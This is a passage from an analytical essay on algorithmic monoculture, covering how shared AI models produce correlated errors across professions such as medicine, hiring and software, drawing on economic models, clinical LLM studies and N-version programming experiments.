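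In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann argue that independence and competence are in tension. Doctors, for example, are competent largely because they have learned the same things from the same textbooks and trials, so where those are wrong, doctors will be wrong together. Dietrich and Spiekermann therefore reject the conclusion that huge groups are infallible but keep the more modest claim that larger groups are more reliable, which means a second opinion can be useful without being fully independent of the first.

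### When a better algorithm makes the group worse

A more accurate tool can improve each user's accuracy and still make results worse for the group. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves this for a simple model of hiring. This possibility is the best-known objection to a profession accepting correlated errors in return for a more accurate tool.

Two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each can rank the candidates with its own recruiter or with an algorithm that gives every user the same ranking. The recruiters' errors are independent, and the algorithm is somewhat more accurate than either recruiter. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available.

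To illustrate the mechanism, suppose there are three candidates and only one is any good. Recruiters rank her first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 61% of the time. These figures come from the Mallows model, one of those used in the paper, in which each pair of candidates in the wrong order multiplies a ranking's probability by a fixed factor, here 0.5 for recruiters and 0.44 for the algorithm. The table gives a firm's chance of hiring the good candidate, averaged over hiring first and hiring second.

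| | Rival uses its recruiter | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its recruiter | 44.2% | 42.8% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 47.0% | 44.1% |

A firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both adopt it. Each then has a 44.1% chance of hiring the good candidate, slightly below the 44.2% they would have had with two separate recruiters. The loss comes from the cases in which the first firm hires the wrong person. In those cases, a second firm with its own recruiter assesses the candidates independently and finds the good one 73% of the time, compared with 69% for a second firm that uses the algorithm and so follows the same flawed list.

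The general proof works in much the same way. If the algorithm were exactly as accurate as a recruiter, the second firm would prefer its recruiter, because an independent ranking is more useful than a shared one from which the rival has already picked. Kleinberg and Raghavan raise the algorithm's accuracy until a firm whose rival uses it is indifferent between the algorithm and a recruiter. At that point the firm gains nothing by adopting the algorithm, but its rival now has a more accurate ranking and more often takes the best candidate first. Both firms are worse off than they would be with two recruiters. If the algorithm becomes very slightly more accurate still, adopting it is each firm's best choice, but the firms together remain worse off. The result resembles Braess's paradox in traffic, where opening a new road can make everyone's journey slower.

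The losses are usually small. In one of the paper's examples, the total value of the two firms' hires falls by about 4%. In another, with three firms, the average value of a hire falls from 0.552 to 0.551. Under some models of the errors, sharing does no harm, and under at least one, the second firm prefers the shared ranking to an equally accurate independent one. In the invented case, the best arrangement is for one firm to use the algorithm and the other its recruiter, which gets the good candidate hired 89.8% of the time, compared with about 88% when both use the same method. This supports keeping some people who work without the algorithm, but not banning it.

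Peng and Garg (2023), in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, found a much larger effect with many firms. If each firm makes its own independent estimate of every applicant, then as the number of firms grows, almost all the jobs go to the best applicants, even though no firm judges well and none share information. This happens because a strong applicant has many chances to impress a firm, instead of the single chance she would have if all firms shared one estimate. The result requires that extreme errors be rare. If they are common enough, weak applicants also impress some firms, and the advantage disappears.

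### The replies in favour of sharing

Of Hedden and Raghavan's three replies, the one about correlated human errors is probably the most important for the professions. Both hiring models are built on the assumption that people err independently when they don't share an algorithm. If unaided doctors' errors already have a correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation of their total is 690 even without AI. If every doctor copied the same model, it would rise to 2,179, which is roughly a threefold increase rather than the hundredfold increase expected under independence. A fair comparison needs the correlation of errors both with and without AI, and critics of AI rarely measure the correlation without it.

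They also reply that firms can choose their source of advice. If everyone relies on one ranking, a firm that looks elsewhere can hire good people the others have missed. In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) used this to put a limit on how much damage a shared ranking can do (the 2021 model is Jon Kleinberg's). They showed that when each firm picks its best source of advice given what the others are doing, the people hired are together worth at least half as much as under the best possible arrangement.

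The proof compares the people firms actually hire with those they would hire under the best arrangement. Earlier firms have already hired some of the second group. If those people account for at least half of the best total, the bound holds immediately. Otherwise, more than half of that total consists of people who are still available when the firm that would hire them under the best arrangement takes its turn. Each firm could have tried to hire them by switching to the source it would use under that arrangement. Since no firm wants to switch, the firms must already be doing at least that well.

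A factor of two is the worst case, and most markets should do better. But the bound assumes that every source is more likely to rank any two candidates correctly than incorrectly. A model that consistently underrates some kind of candidate violates that assumption. If the wrong order can be up to twice as likely as the right one, the bound weakens to a factor of five, and with no restriction on the errors, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of firms. The bound is therefore less reassuring about shared systematic errors, which cause most of the trouble in a profession, than about random ones.

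Finally, Hedden and Raghavan reply that a single algorithm can contain diversity. Instead of each using a different model, 25 firms could all use an ensemble, which averages the scores of the 25 models. This is still a monoculture, since every firm follows the same ranking, but it combines the information from all the models.

Hedden and Raghavan tested this in a simulation with 1,000 candidates. Each candidate's true quality came from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and each estimate had a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5. In ordinary monoculture all firms shared one estimate, in polyculture each firm had its own, and in ensemble monoculture all firms used the average of the polyculture estimates. They scored the hires on a scale from the worst possible group to the best and averaged over 1,000 runs. The ensemble scored highest for every number of firms they tried,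 with polyculture close behind and ordinary monoculture somewhat further back. The order was the same whether firms hired one at a time or all made offers at once.

That is a good argument against the idea that uniformity itself is the problem. In polyculture each decision uses only one firm's information, while the ensemble uses every firm's information for every decision. But the simulation gave the firms independent errors, and the ensemble depends on that as much as polyculture does. Averaging 25 independent estimates cuts the error from 0.5 to 0.1. If the errors have a correlation of 0.4, averaging cuts it only to 0.33, and adding more estimates would never bring it below 0.32.

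Ensembles of language models have been disappointing because their members share errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but when models failed they mostly chose the same wrong answer, so that answer could win the vote even when some models were right. Kohli's nine models reached 72% by majority vote on one dataset, where independent voters with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of such gaps.

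Kohli's nine models were wrong 32% of the time on average, while their majority vote was wrong 28% of the time and the best single model 28.2%. A hospital would therefore gain a little from using all nine if it didn't know which was best, but could do about as well with the best model alone if it did.

A vendor could also train several models on one dataset and combine them. *Monoculture Robust Learning* separates the errors this can fix from those it can't. If a model fails because of random choices made during training, another training run may succeed. But if the data contain no patients of some rare kind, every run can fail on them. For a condition that affects one person in 1,000, a dataset of 1,000 randomly chosen patients has a 37% chance of including nobody who has it. With 5,000 patients the chance falls below 1%, so here more data would help far more than more models.

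Hedden and Raghavan admit that ensembles may be impractical in hiring, since asking every firm's recruiters about every candidate would defeat the purpose of an algorithm. Running several AI models on one patient's record costs much less, but collecting the opinions of 25 doctors does not. A cheap medical ensemble would therefore probably consist of models alone, and its opinions would be no more independent than the models are of one another.

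### From job applicants to patients

In hiring, much of the debate is about exclusion, the worry that a shared algorithm will shut the same people out of every job. Peng and Garg reply that with a fixed number of jobs, the algorithm may change who goes without work but doesn't change how many do. Patients don't compete for a fixed number of correct diagnoses, so the exclusion argument mostly drops out, and so does the reply. (They do compete for transplant organs and intensive-care beds, where the hiring models may fit quite well.)

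The paradox about accuracy doesn't arise when each patient sees only one doctor. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, the second firm's result depends on whom the first one hired. Doctors with different patients don't compete in this way, so a more accurate shared model then always gives more correct diagnoses on average.

The remaining argument, about information, applies most directly to second opinions. Suppose unaided doctors miss a certain kind of tumour 5% of the time and a shared model misses it 2% of the time. A patient who sees two doctors has a 0.25% chance that both miss the tumour if they err independently, but a 2% chance if both adopt the model's answer. If a disagreement leads to a biopsy or another test that settles the matter, the tumour is eight times as likely to go undetected when the doctors rely on the model, even though the model is more accurate than either of them.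 This is another case of Kleinberg and Raghavan's paradox, but with a much larger loss.

Here too, the comparison depends on how independent the doctors' errors are. If two reviewers each err with probability *p* and their errors have correlation *ρ*, both are wrong with probability *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*), their double-fault rate. For doctors who each miss 5%, this rate reaches the model's 2% when *ρ* is about 0.37. If unaided doctors' errors on the same scan are more correlated than that, even a patient with two opinions is better off with the model.

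The protection from free choice does not carry over well to medicine. An employer benefits from finding a good candidate whom everyone else overlooked, but a doctor gains no such advantage from using an unusual tool, and malpractice law may make her colleagues' tool the safer choice. The bound of two depends on people switching whenever another source of advice would give better results, and a doctor may have no reason to switch.

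Hedden and Raghavan think the most compelling objection to monoculture is that it may stop people from learning. In their model, people repeatedly choose between two options with unknown success rates and always take whichever has done better so far. If the better option has an unlucky start, a group that shares all its results may abandon it for good. Several separate groups are less likely to all have the same bad luck, so at least one is more likely to keep trying it. In simulations of 1,000 choices, more groups meant fewer failures to identify the better option. Hedden and Raghavan also prove that separate groups do better whenever the sequence of choices is long enough.

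Hiring limits this problem because firms can't all employ the same favourite and have to try other people. But every doctor can prescribe the same drug, so prescribing fits the model more closely, which supports Froomkin and colleagues' fear that medical knowledge would stagnate. A fairly small change may be enough to fix this. Hedden and Raghavan point to work showing that a little randomness, or a minority who don't follow the recommendation, can generate enough evidence for everyone. Clinical trials already vary treatment deliberately to produce such evidence.

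### How much accuracy pays for how much correlation

If each wrong diagnosis does the same harm regardless of how many others occur, correlation doesn't affect expected harm and the profession should use the most accurate tool. Correlation matters when harm rises faster than the number of errors. Ten thousand patients needing urgent re-examination in one month could overwhelm clinics that would have coped with 500, and an insurer could run out of money.

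A simple way to represent this is to set the harm from *N* errors at *N*(1 + *N*/*K*), where *K* is the number of errors at which the average harm per error doubles. Expected harm then depends on the average of *N*², which is the variance of *N* plus the square of its mean. We can then calculate how accurate a shared model must be to do no more expected harm than ten thousand doctors who are each wrong 5% of the time.

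| Errors at which harm per error doubles (*K*) | One model against independent doctors | One model against doctors with a correlation of 0.1 | Two independent models, each followed by half the profession, against doctors with a correlation of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 10,000 | 2.6% | 2.9% | 3.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.7% | 1.1% | 2.0% |
| 100 | 0.3% | 0.8% | 1.5% |

The percentages are the highest error rates at which the models break even, assuming that doctors always adopt the model's answer. A model that is wrong 2% of the time is worth adopting if harm per error doubles only when all 10,000 patients are affected. If it doubles when 1,000 are affected, the same model does more expected harm than the doctors, even though it makes 300 fewer errors on average. As *K* shrinks, the break-even rate against independent doctors approaches 0.25%, or 5% squared, because when harm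 rises steeply, the total depends mainly on how often errors happen together, and two independent doctors are both wrong 0.25% of the time.

Expected harm could rise more slowly than the number of errors if early discovery and a central correction cut most large clusters short. A shared model might then be preferable even at 5%. Nobody seems to have estimated *K* for a profession, so the table is more useful for identifying which facts matter than for choosing a policy.

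The last column of the table shows the value of a second model. At a *K* of 1,000, splitting the profession between two independent models nearly doubles the error rate it can tolerate. It could therefore make sense to have some doctors use a slightly worse model, even though each of their patients would face a slightly higher risk of error.

Belgaid (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture in Machine Learning-based Site-Specific Fertilizer Recommendation*, works out when that trade is worthwhile for farms. Let *r*₁ and *r*₂ be the average squared errors of the better and worse models. Let *ρ* now be the fraction of a model's squared error that all its users share, and *λ* the weight on the squared total error across all farms, relative to each farm's own loss. With many farms, moving a few to the worse model reduces the total loss if *λ* is greater than (*r*₂ − *r*₁)/(2*ρr*₁). If the worse model's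 average squared error is 10% higher and a quarter of the error is shared, *λ* only has to exceed 0.2.

The formula doesn't carry over exactly to diagnosis, because two wrong diagnoses never cancel out the way too much fertilizer on one farm can offset too little on another. Belgaid's numbers are also illustrative, and he assumed the *λ* of 20 rather than measuring it. On those assumptions, spreading five kinds of Moroccan cereal farm across three models cut the modelled loss by 11% to 42% when the models' common errors were independent of each other. The reduction fell to between 1% and 16% when those errors had a correlation of 0.5, and to almost nothing at 0.95.

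## How many independent models stand behind professional tools

In the calculations above, splitting a profession between two models nearly doubled the error rate it could tolerate, but only if the models erred independently. A second product doesn't guarantee independence, because products from rival companies can be wrong about the same cases. A profession's protection depends on how many products its members use, what those products have in common and how often their errors coincide.

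### How many clinicians use one product

American medicine is an example of concentration. The JAMA study of OpenEvidence covers 271 million queries from 952,008 clinicians, including 556,200 physicians, between January 2024 and June 2026. TechTarget describes the service as the most widely used of its kind in the country. The average active user sent 18 queries a month at the start of the period and 39.5 at the end. The 703,265 people who used it in June 2026 therefore sent about 28 million queries that month, a tenth of the total for all thirty months.

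The share of each month's users who came back the next month also rose, from about 70% in early 2024 to about 90% by 2026. A third of physicians' queries were about treatment and another 14% were about diagnosis, so the answers to many of them could affect what happens to a patient.

The heaviest users may be the least able to spot a mistake. Clinicians with less than ten years in practice sent 43.4 queries a month, compared with 29.9 for those with twenty or more. Anesthesiologists, like surgeons, mostly asked about specialties other than their own (73% of their queries). Physicians mainly looked for studies and guidelines within their own specialty, and for information about diseases and drugs outside it.

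The study counts users rather than market share, and a doctor may consult several services and compare the answers. Still, a systematic error in this one product could reach several hundred thousand clinicians within a month. Other software can spread errors without anyone asking it a question, as the QRISK2 fault did through a calculator built into the record system.

### What different products have in common

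A base model is only one of the things that rival products can share. They can overlap at four layers.

| Layer | What users share | How one mistake spreads | Does switching vendor help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | The vendor's software, its instructions to the model and its links to patient or client records | A faulty transfer of data, as with QRISK2, affects everyone who uses the product | Usually |
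| Base model | The general model on which the vendor built the product | Every product on that model can misjudge the same kind of case | Only if the new vendor uses a different base model |
| Training data | The books, articles and web pages from which developers trained their models | Models from separate companies learn the same false or outdated claim | Often not, since developers train on much of the same public text |
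| Reference sources | The guidelines, statutes or articles that a product looks up before answering | An error on one page reaches every product that retrieves it | Not if the new product retrieves the same page |

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, analyzes software security in a similar way. Engineering standards treat a reviewer as independent if it has its own technical staff, management and budget. Ghanem points out that two organizations could meet all three conditions but license the same model, and so have the same blind spots. His argument is mostly theoretical, but it applies equally well to two hospitals, or to a law firm and the outside counsel who checks its work.

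Outsiders often can't tell which layers two products share, because developers don't consistently disclose how they built their proprietary models, but errors sometimes give a hint. Kim and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 were both wrong on about 22% of the questions in one test, and on those questions they gave the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time. The figure was 97% for two Llama models, one of which Meta had built on a close relative of the other. The researchers knew of no public statement connecting the Google and Writer models. Matching answers don't prove a common origin, but a buyer who chose these two models for variety would have gained almost none.

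A shared reference source can help or hurt, depending on the source. In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested 34 models on 200 written radiology questions. Without references, the models averaged 73.5% accuracy, and on 12.0% of questions they chose a wrong answer that could plausibly cause meaningful harm. When the researchers gave every model the same passages from Radiopaedia, an online radiology reference, accuracy rose to 76.0% and potentially harmful errors fell to 9.6%.

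The researchers also formed four groups of three models each. With the Radiopaedia passages, the models were right more often than without references, but the share of questions on which all three members of a group chose the same wrong answer rose from 5.9% to 6.5% on average. That increase is only about one question in 200, so it is weak evidence that the shared source caused more unanimous errors. When the models were given a short explanation that clinicians had written to support the correct answer, accuracy reached 94.1% and harmful errors fell to 2.6%. No real product could have references that good for every question, but the result shows how much a profession could gain from a well-kept common source.

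### Whether a different company's model makes different mistakes

Kim and colleagues found 60% agreement on wrong answers in a first set of models, then repeated the analysis on a larger set of 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options. When two models in the larger set were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% if they had chosen at random. Every pair agreed more often than the 13% expected by chance.

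They then estimated how strongly particular features of the models were associated with this agreement. In the first set, two models from the same company agreed on their errors only 2.2 percentage points more often than two similar models from different companies. In the larger set, the difference was 6.6 points, and sharing an underlying architecture added another 7.6 points.

Accuracy mattered more in the first set. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on their errors 13.5 points more often than two average models. In the larger set, the difference was 5 points. Replacing one good model with another from a different company would therefore probably leave most of the shared wrong answers in place. Goel and colleagues (2025), whose work Kim and colleagues summarize, also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, using a measure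 that adjusts for accuracy and accounts for the probability each model gives to each answer.

These percentages measure something different from *ρ*, the correlation in the earlier formulas. Kim and colleagues look only at questions that both models got wrong and check whether the wrong answers match, while *ρ* depends on how often both models are wrong on the same question. Suppose two models each miss 10% of questions. If their misses are independent but they always choose the same wrong option when both miss, their agreement on errors is 100% and *ρ* is 0. If they miss exactly the same questions but each chooses at random among three wrong options, their agreement is 33% and *ρ* is 1.

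Both quantities matter to a doctor who asks two models. If the models are wrong in different ways, she can see that they disagree and investigate, but she gets no warning if they give the same wrong answer.

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* is the best source for values of *ρ*. It found an average correlation of 0.68 between runs of one model, which means that ten copies carry about as much information as 1.4 independent forecasters. Going from five copies to forty raised the equivalent number of independent forecasters only from 1.41 to 1.48. Models from four different families had an average correlation of 0.40, which makes ten of them equivalent to about 2.2 independent forecasters. That is close to Kohli's result of 2.18 for nine models from seven developers.

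A second opinion from a different model (error correlation 0.40) is better than one from another run of the same model (0.68), but it is still far from independent. If each model misses 5% of tumours, two runs of the same model would both miss 3.5%, two different models would both miss 2.2%, and two independent models would both miss 0.25%. Switching to a different model would prevent about two in five of the shared misses, while switching to an independent one would prevent more than nine in ten.

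The two kinds of agreement can also be combined. Suppose two models each err 10% of the time, their errors have a correlation of 0.4, and they give the same wrong answer on 60% of the questions they both miss. They would then agree on a wrong answer 2.8% of the time. If their errors were independent and their wrong answers random, the figure would be 0.3%.

The 0.40 estimate may not hold for medicine or law. The experiment simulated a prediction market using questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions. Different models were probably trained on the same misconceptions, so the test may exaggerate how alike they are. The models were also far smaller than the leading ones. If Kim and colleagues' pattern holds for larger models, their errors would be more alike, so testing small models may understate the similarity.

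Some of the correlation between runs of one model seems to come from preference optimization, a step in the final stage of training in which developers adjust the model towards answers that people or other models have preferred. In one family of models, this step raised the correlation between runs from 0.56 to 0.80 in the smaller version and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the larger one. Buyers generally want consistent answers, but they learn less from asking a more consistent model the same question twice.

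When the researchers told ten copies of the same model to take different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, the correlation fell from 0.60 to 0.44 with no measurable loss of accuracy. In this experiment, changing the instructions lowered the correlation nearly as much as switching vendors.

### When every answer agrees and is wrong

Medical studies show how misleading agreement can be. In *Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026), a system drew eight answers to each medical exam question from Qwen3-8B, a small open model. All eight agreed immediately on 746 questions but were wrong on 100 of those, or about 8% of the whole test. If the errors had been independent, even a model that was wrong half the time would have given eight wrong answers on only 0.4% of the questions. On a set of much harder, expert-level questions, 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong.

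Wang and colleagues then had the system search for documents that contradicted the agreed answer and asked the model to reconsider. Depending on the test, this overturned 14% to 26.5% of the wrong answers and 3.3% to 5.5% of the right ones. A changed answer was therefore a useful warning sign, but at least 70% of the wrong answers survived. All eight answers came from one small model, so the study is evidence against asking the same model repeatedly but doesn't show whether combining different models would help.

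Giving the copies separate roles and letting them confer doesn't reliably solve the problem. Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, examined 14,400 cases handled by systems that imitate a meeting of specialists. In 98% of cases, the simulated specialists at some point repeated their initial views instead of going back to the evidence. In 5%, the final answer suppressed a correct minority view. These failures were counted by an automated auditor that human experts had checked on a sample. Conferring made some systems more accurate, but many did worse than a single model when that model was already good.

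Different models also make potentially harmful errors on the same questions. In the radiology study by Wind and colleagues, the average model made such an error on 12% of the questions without references. But on each of the 15 worst questions, between 18 and 33 of the 34 models made one. Those 15 questions were 7.5% of the test and produced at least a third of all the potentially harmful errors. If the models had erred independently at the average rate, about four would have made a potentially harmful error on any given question, and 18 or more would almost never have.

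*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence for mixing models. The study used 100 real cases in which primary-care doctors had asked specialists for advice. One model wrote recommendations, and one or two others then reviewed and revised them to prevent harm. The five best three-model teams beat the five best single models by 8.0 percentage points on a safety score that gives severe harms more weight. Teams with more varied models from more companies also scored higher on average.

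The 8-point gap is probably somewhat overstated. The researchers tried many more combinations than single models, so the best five combinations were more likely to have scored well by chance. The link between variety and safety is harder to dismiss because it doesn't depend on selecting the top performers.

It also fits the disappointing results from voting. About 77% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend a critical test. A single reviewing model can fix an omission by recommending the missing test, but in a vote most of the models have to recommend it. Mixing models may therefore help most when each can add to the others' work, and least when the majority decides.

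### What separately written programs show

Software engineers once hoped that separately written programs would make different mistakes, as hospitals might now hope of separate models. If several teams write a program from one specification, a computer can run all the versions and take the majority answer. This works very well if the versions fail independently. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested that assumption with 27 programs written by students at two universities, who worked without communicating. They ran each program on a million inputs and found that the programs failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

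David Eckhardt and Larry Lee had given a mathematical explanation the year before. Suppose one reviewer has a probability *b*(*x*) of failing on case *x* and another has a probability *t*(*x*). If they work separately, the chance that both fail on that case is *b*(*x*)*t*(*x*). Averaged over all cases, it is

chance that both fail = (average of *b*) × (average of *t*) + covariance of *b* and *t*

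The covariance is positive when cases that are hard for one reviewer tend to be hard for the other. For the two doctors in the earlier example, who missed only hard cases, it raises the chance that both miss a case from the 1% that independence would predict to 2%.

If each doctor instead found the other's hard cases easy, the covariance would be −1% and they would never miss the same case. Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller used this possibility to show that deliberately different methods can fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. For a buyer, finding a second reviewer who is good at what the first does badly is therefore a more useful goal than using as many models as possible.

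*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI. Five coding systems, running 23 models between them, were given the original specification for a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each combination wrote the program in three languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed an initial test of 200 cases, and 27 of those made no errors on a million inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

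Most of the shared failures came from one mistake in geometry. Each program had to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. When the points lie almost in a straight line, the first circle is far larger than the second. The published counts suggest that about 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 inputs. A 200-case test would catch an error that rare only about 8% of the time, so it is not surprising that the programs passed.

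Using different coding systems reduced shared failures only slightly. Among pairs of imperfect programs from the same system, 65% failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 55% of pairs from different systems.

Even so, majority voting among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and the researchers recommend the technique. Voting helped much more against one bad program than against the shared mistake. The bad program failed 10,469 times, more than half of all the failures, and any two good programs could outvote it. If 18 of 48 programs have the shared mistake, it affects 37.5% of single programs and a majority of the programs in 31% of all possible groups of three.

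Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, ran a larger test, with twelve models and 224 programming problems. On average, a single program was fully correct 88% of the time, and a majority vote of five was correct 91% of the time. That gain was 44% of what independent errors would have produced. When one model wrote all the programs, the gain was less than 30% of what independent errors would have produced. The choice of model mattered much more than the programming language or the wording of the instructions. Using different models is therefore worthwhile, but a calculation that assumes independent errors would overstate the benefit.

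### Whether hard questions explain the agreement

Models can be wrong on the same questions just because those questions are hard. Jo reanalysed the data from Kim and colleagues with a method that estimates both the difficulty of each question and the ability of each model. Much of the apparent correlation between models' errors disappeared, and for some pairs of models the correlation became slightly negative.

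The same paper shows that this method can hide a real monoculture, so its objection to most of the evidence so far may be less serious than it looks. The method infers a question's difficulty from how many models get it wrong, so if all the models share a blind spot, the questions it affects just look difficult. In one experiment, 40 closely related models predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. Their errors seemed almost unrelated when the analysis included only those models, but the correlation became visible once it included other types of model that got different people wrong. The same thing happened with OpenAI's language models. Jo can't say whether difficult questions or shared blind spots explain the agreement in the original data, and proves that a flexible enough baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement.

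A claim of low agreement between models needs a baseline. In *LiveMedBench*, Yan, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested models on 2,756 cases from online medical communities. They listed the 100 lowest-scoring cases for each of several leading models and compared the lists. The average overlap, defined as the number of cases on both lists divided by the number on at least one, was 0.24. They called this low and concluded that the failures came from gaps specific to each model.

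An overlap of 0.24 means that two lists of 100 cases shared about 39. Two random lists of 100 from the 2,756 cases would share between three and four on average, an overlap of about 0.018. The models' worst cases therefore coincided more than ten times as often as expected by chance. Yan and colleagues are right that most of each list was different, but the result doesn't show that the models fail independently. The exact figure may be unreliable because the scoring turned every negative score into zero. If a model had more than 100 zeros, the choice of its 100 "worst" cases was partly arbitrary.

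The models also failed in similar ways on different cases. An AI classifier attributed 35–48% of each model's failures to neglecting the patient's particular circumstances, and another 22–32% to applying a guideline too broadly. A profession could therefore see the same type of mistake from every product even if no two products failed on the same patient, and tests that compare models case by case would not detect this.

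When a doctor consults two models and both are wrong, the remedy depends on whether the case is hard for everyone or the models share a blind spot. A doctor working without a model could catch an error that comes from a shared blind spot, but if the case is hard for everyone, neither that doctor nor a different model will help. Nobody can tell the two causes apart by looking at models alone, so the comparison has to include people.

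### How doctors' errors differ from models' errors

Zöller and colleagues (2025) compared the errors of physicians and AI models on 2,133 written cases. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) reports that Zöller's team found that physicians' errors differed more from models' errors than different models' errors differed from one another. This suggests that a hospital already using one model would gain more variety from a doctor's own judgment than from a second model.

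The likely reason is that some human errors have causes that don't affect models. In a survey of 6,695 physicians, those with burnout or fatigue were more likely to report a major error. Doctors also give too much weight to diagnoses they have encountered recently. Errors of this kind depend on each doctor's recent circumstances, so they should be scattered across a profession.

But people's errors correlate too, as Knight and Leveson's programmers showed. Doctors share guidelines and textbooks, which also shape the models because developers train them largely on what doctors have written. In breast screening, tumours that are difficult for radiologists are also difficult for AI. However, the gap between people and models in Zöller's study suggests that professionals would lose some independence by deferring to the same model.

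A model's independence from the clinician is also easy to lose. Amoei and colleagues describe an analysis of 58 cases from a randomized trial in which a model gave its opinion either before or after the clinician. The model listed all of the clinician's suggested diagnoses in 48% of cases when it went second, but in only 3% when it went first. A doctor who includes her own theory in the question may therefore get an answer that repeats it but looks like a second opinion.

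Amoei and colleagues propose that each hospital measure the overlap between its clinicians' errors and a model's before adopting the model. Clinicians first record their own diagnosis and plan without seeing the model's answer. The hospital then runs the model on the same information, compares both answers with an agreed correct one, and counts how often the clinician, the model or both were wrong. Their worked example uses invented results for 1,000 cases.

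| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician right | 845 | 60 |
| Clinician wrong | 80 | 15 |

The clinicians are wrong in 9.5% of cases and the model in 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.71% of cases. The double-fault rate is 1.5%, which is 2.1 times as high but corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.1, well below the 0.40 between different models in the prediction-market experiment. The model is right in 80 of the 95 cases that the clinicians get wrong, or 84%, compared with 92.5% if the errors were independent. It would still be a very useful second reader if someone recognized when to believe it.

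A hospital choosing between two models can't tell from their overall accuracy which would correct more of its clinicians' errors. If the clinicians miss 10% of cases, a 90% accurate model that misses exactly the same cases can't correct any of their errors, while an equally accurate model that misses none of those cases could correct them all.

The main difficulty is getting enough cases. Amoei and colleagues suggest rejecting a model if the double-fault rate is more than 1.2 times what independence predicts, and asking for more cases if the result is too uncertain. In their example, independence predicts only seven shared errors in 1,000 cases, so a few more or fewer can change the verdict. Even if the errors were independent, the model would clearly pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000. Few hospitals could establish the correct answers for 20,000 cases,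 let alone repeat this after every update.

Hospitals that use the same model could pool their results, but this could hide a problem that affects only one hospital's patients. Amoei and colleagues know of no published audit that compares unaided clinicians with a fixed model on a hospital's own cases in this way. They advise repeating the comparison with clinicians who can see the model's answer, because independence measured while clinicians work alone may not last once they use the tool.

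## How deference copies a model's error into human decisions

Clinicians who use a model stay independent of it only if they don't adopt its wrong answers. The probability that they adopt a wrong answer can be converted into a correlation between their errors, and experiments give some idea of how large that probability is.

### From deference to correlation

Suppose each of the ten thousand doctors adopts the shared model's answer with probability *d* and otherwise judges alone. The model has a 5% chance of being wrong about the unusual presentation, and so does each doctor who judges alone. If *d* is 0.8 and the model is wrong, about 8,000 doctors copy its mistake, and about 100 of the other 2,000 make their own. If the model is right, only about 100 doctors are wrong. The average is still 500 wrong diagnoses, but the actual number is now close to either 8,100 or 100.

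The same reasoning gives the correlation when two doctors see one patient. Let *p* be the error rate of both the doctors and the model. With probability *d*², both doctors adopt the model's answer, and both are then wrong with probability *p*. Otherwise at least one of them judges alone, so their errors are independent and both are wrong with probability *p*². Overall,

chance that both are wrong = *d*²*p* + (1 − *d*²)*p*² = *p*² + *d*²·*p*(1 − *p*)

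This is the earlier formula for the double-fault rate, *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*), with *d*² in place of *ρ*, so the correlation between the doctors' errors is *d*².

If the doctors use different models whose errors have a correlation of *r*, the correlation between the doctors' errors becomes *d*²*r*. With *d* = 0.8 and *r* = 0.6, it is 0.64 × 0.6, or about 0.38. The effective number of independent judgments can't exceed one divided by the correlation, so any number of these doctors is equivalent to at most about 2.6 independent ones.

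| Deference *d* | Correlation, same model | Most independent judgments | Correlation, different models (*r* = 0.6) | Most independent judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 25 | 0.02 | 42 |
| 0.4 | 0.16 | 6.3 | 0.10 | 10.4 |
| 0.6 | 0.36 | 2.8 | 0.22 | 4.6 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 1.6 | 0.38 | 2.6 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.60 | 1.7 |

Because the formula squares *d*, modest changes in deference have a large effect on the correlation. When doctors defer 80% of the time, giving them different models cuts the correlation from 0.64 to 0.38. Keeping one model but reducing deference to 60% cuts it slightly more, to 0.36. If two doctors defer at different rates, the product of their rates replaces *d*², so a reviewer who never defers adds an independent judgment however often her colleague defers.

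### Where the formula breaks down

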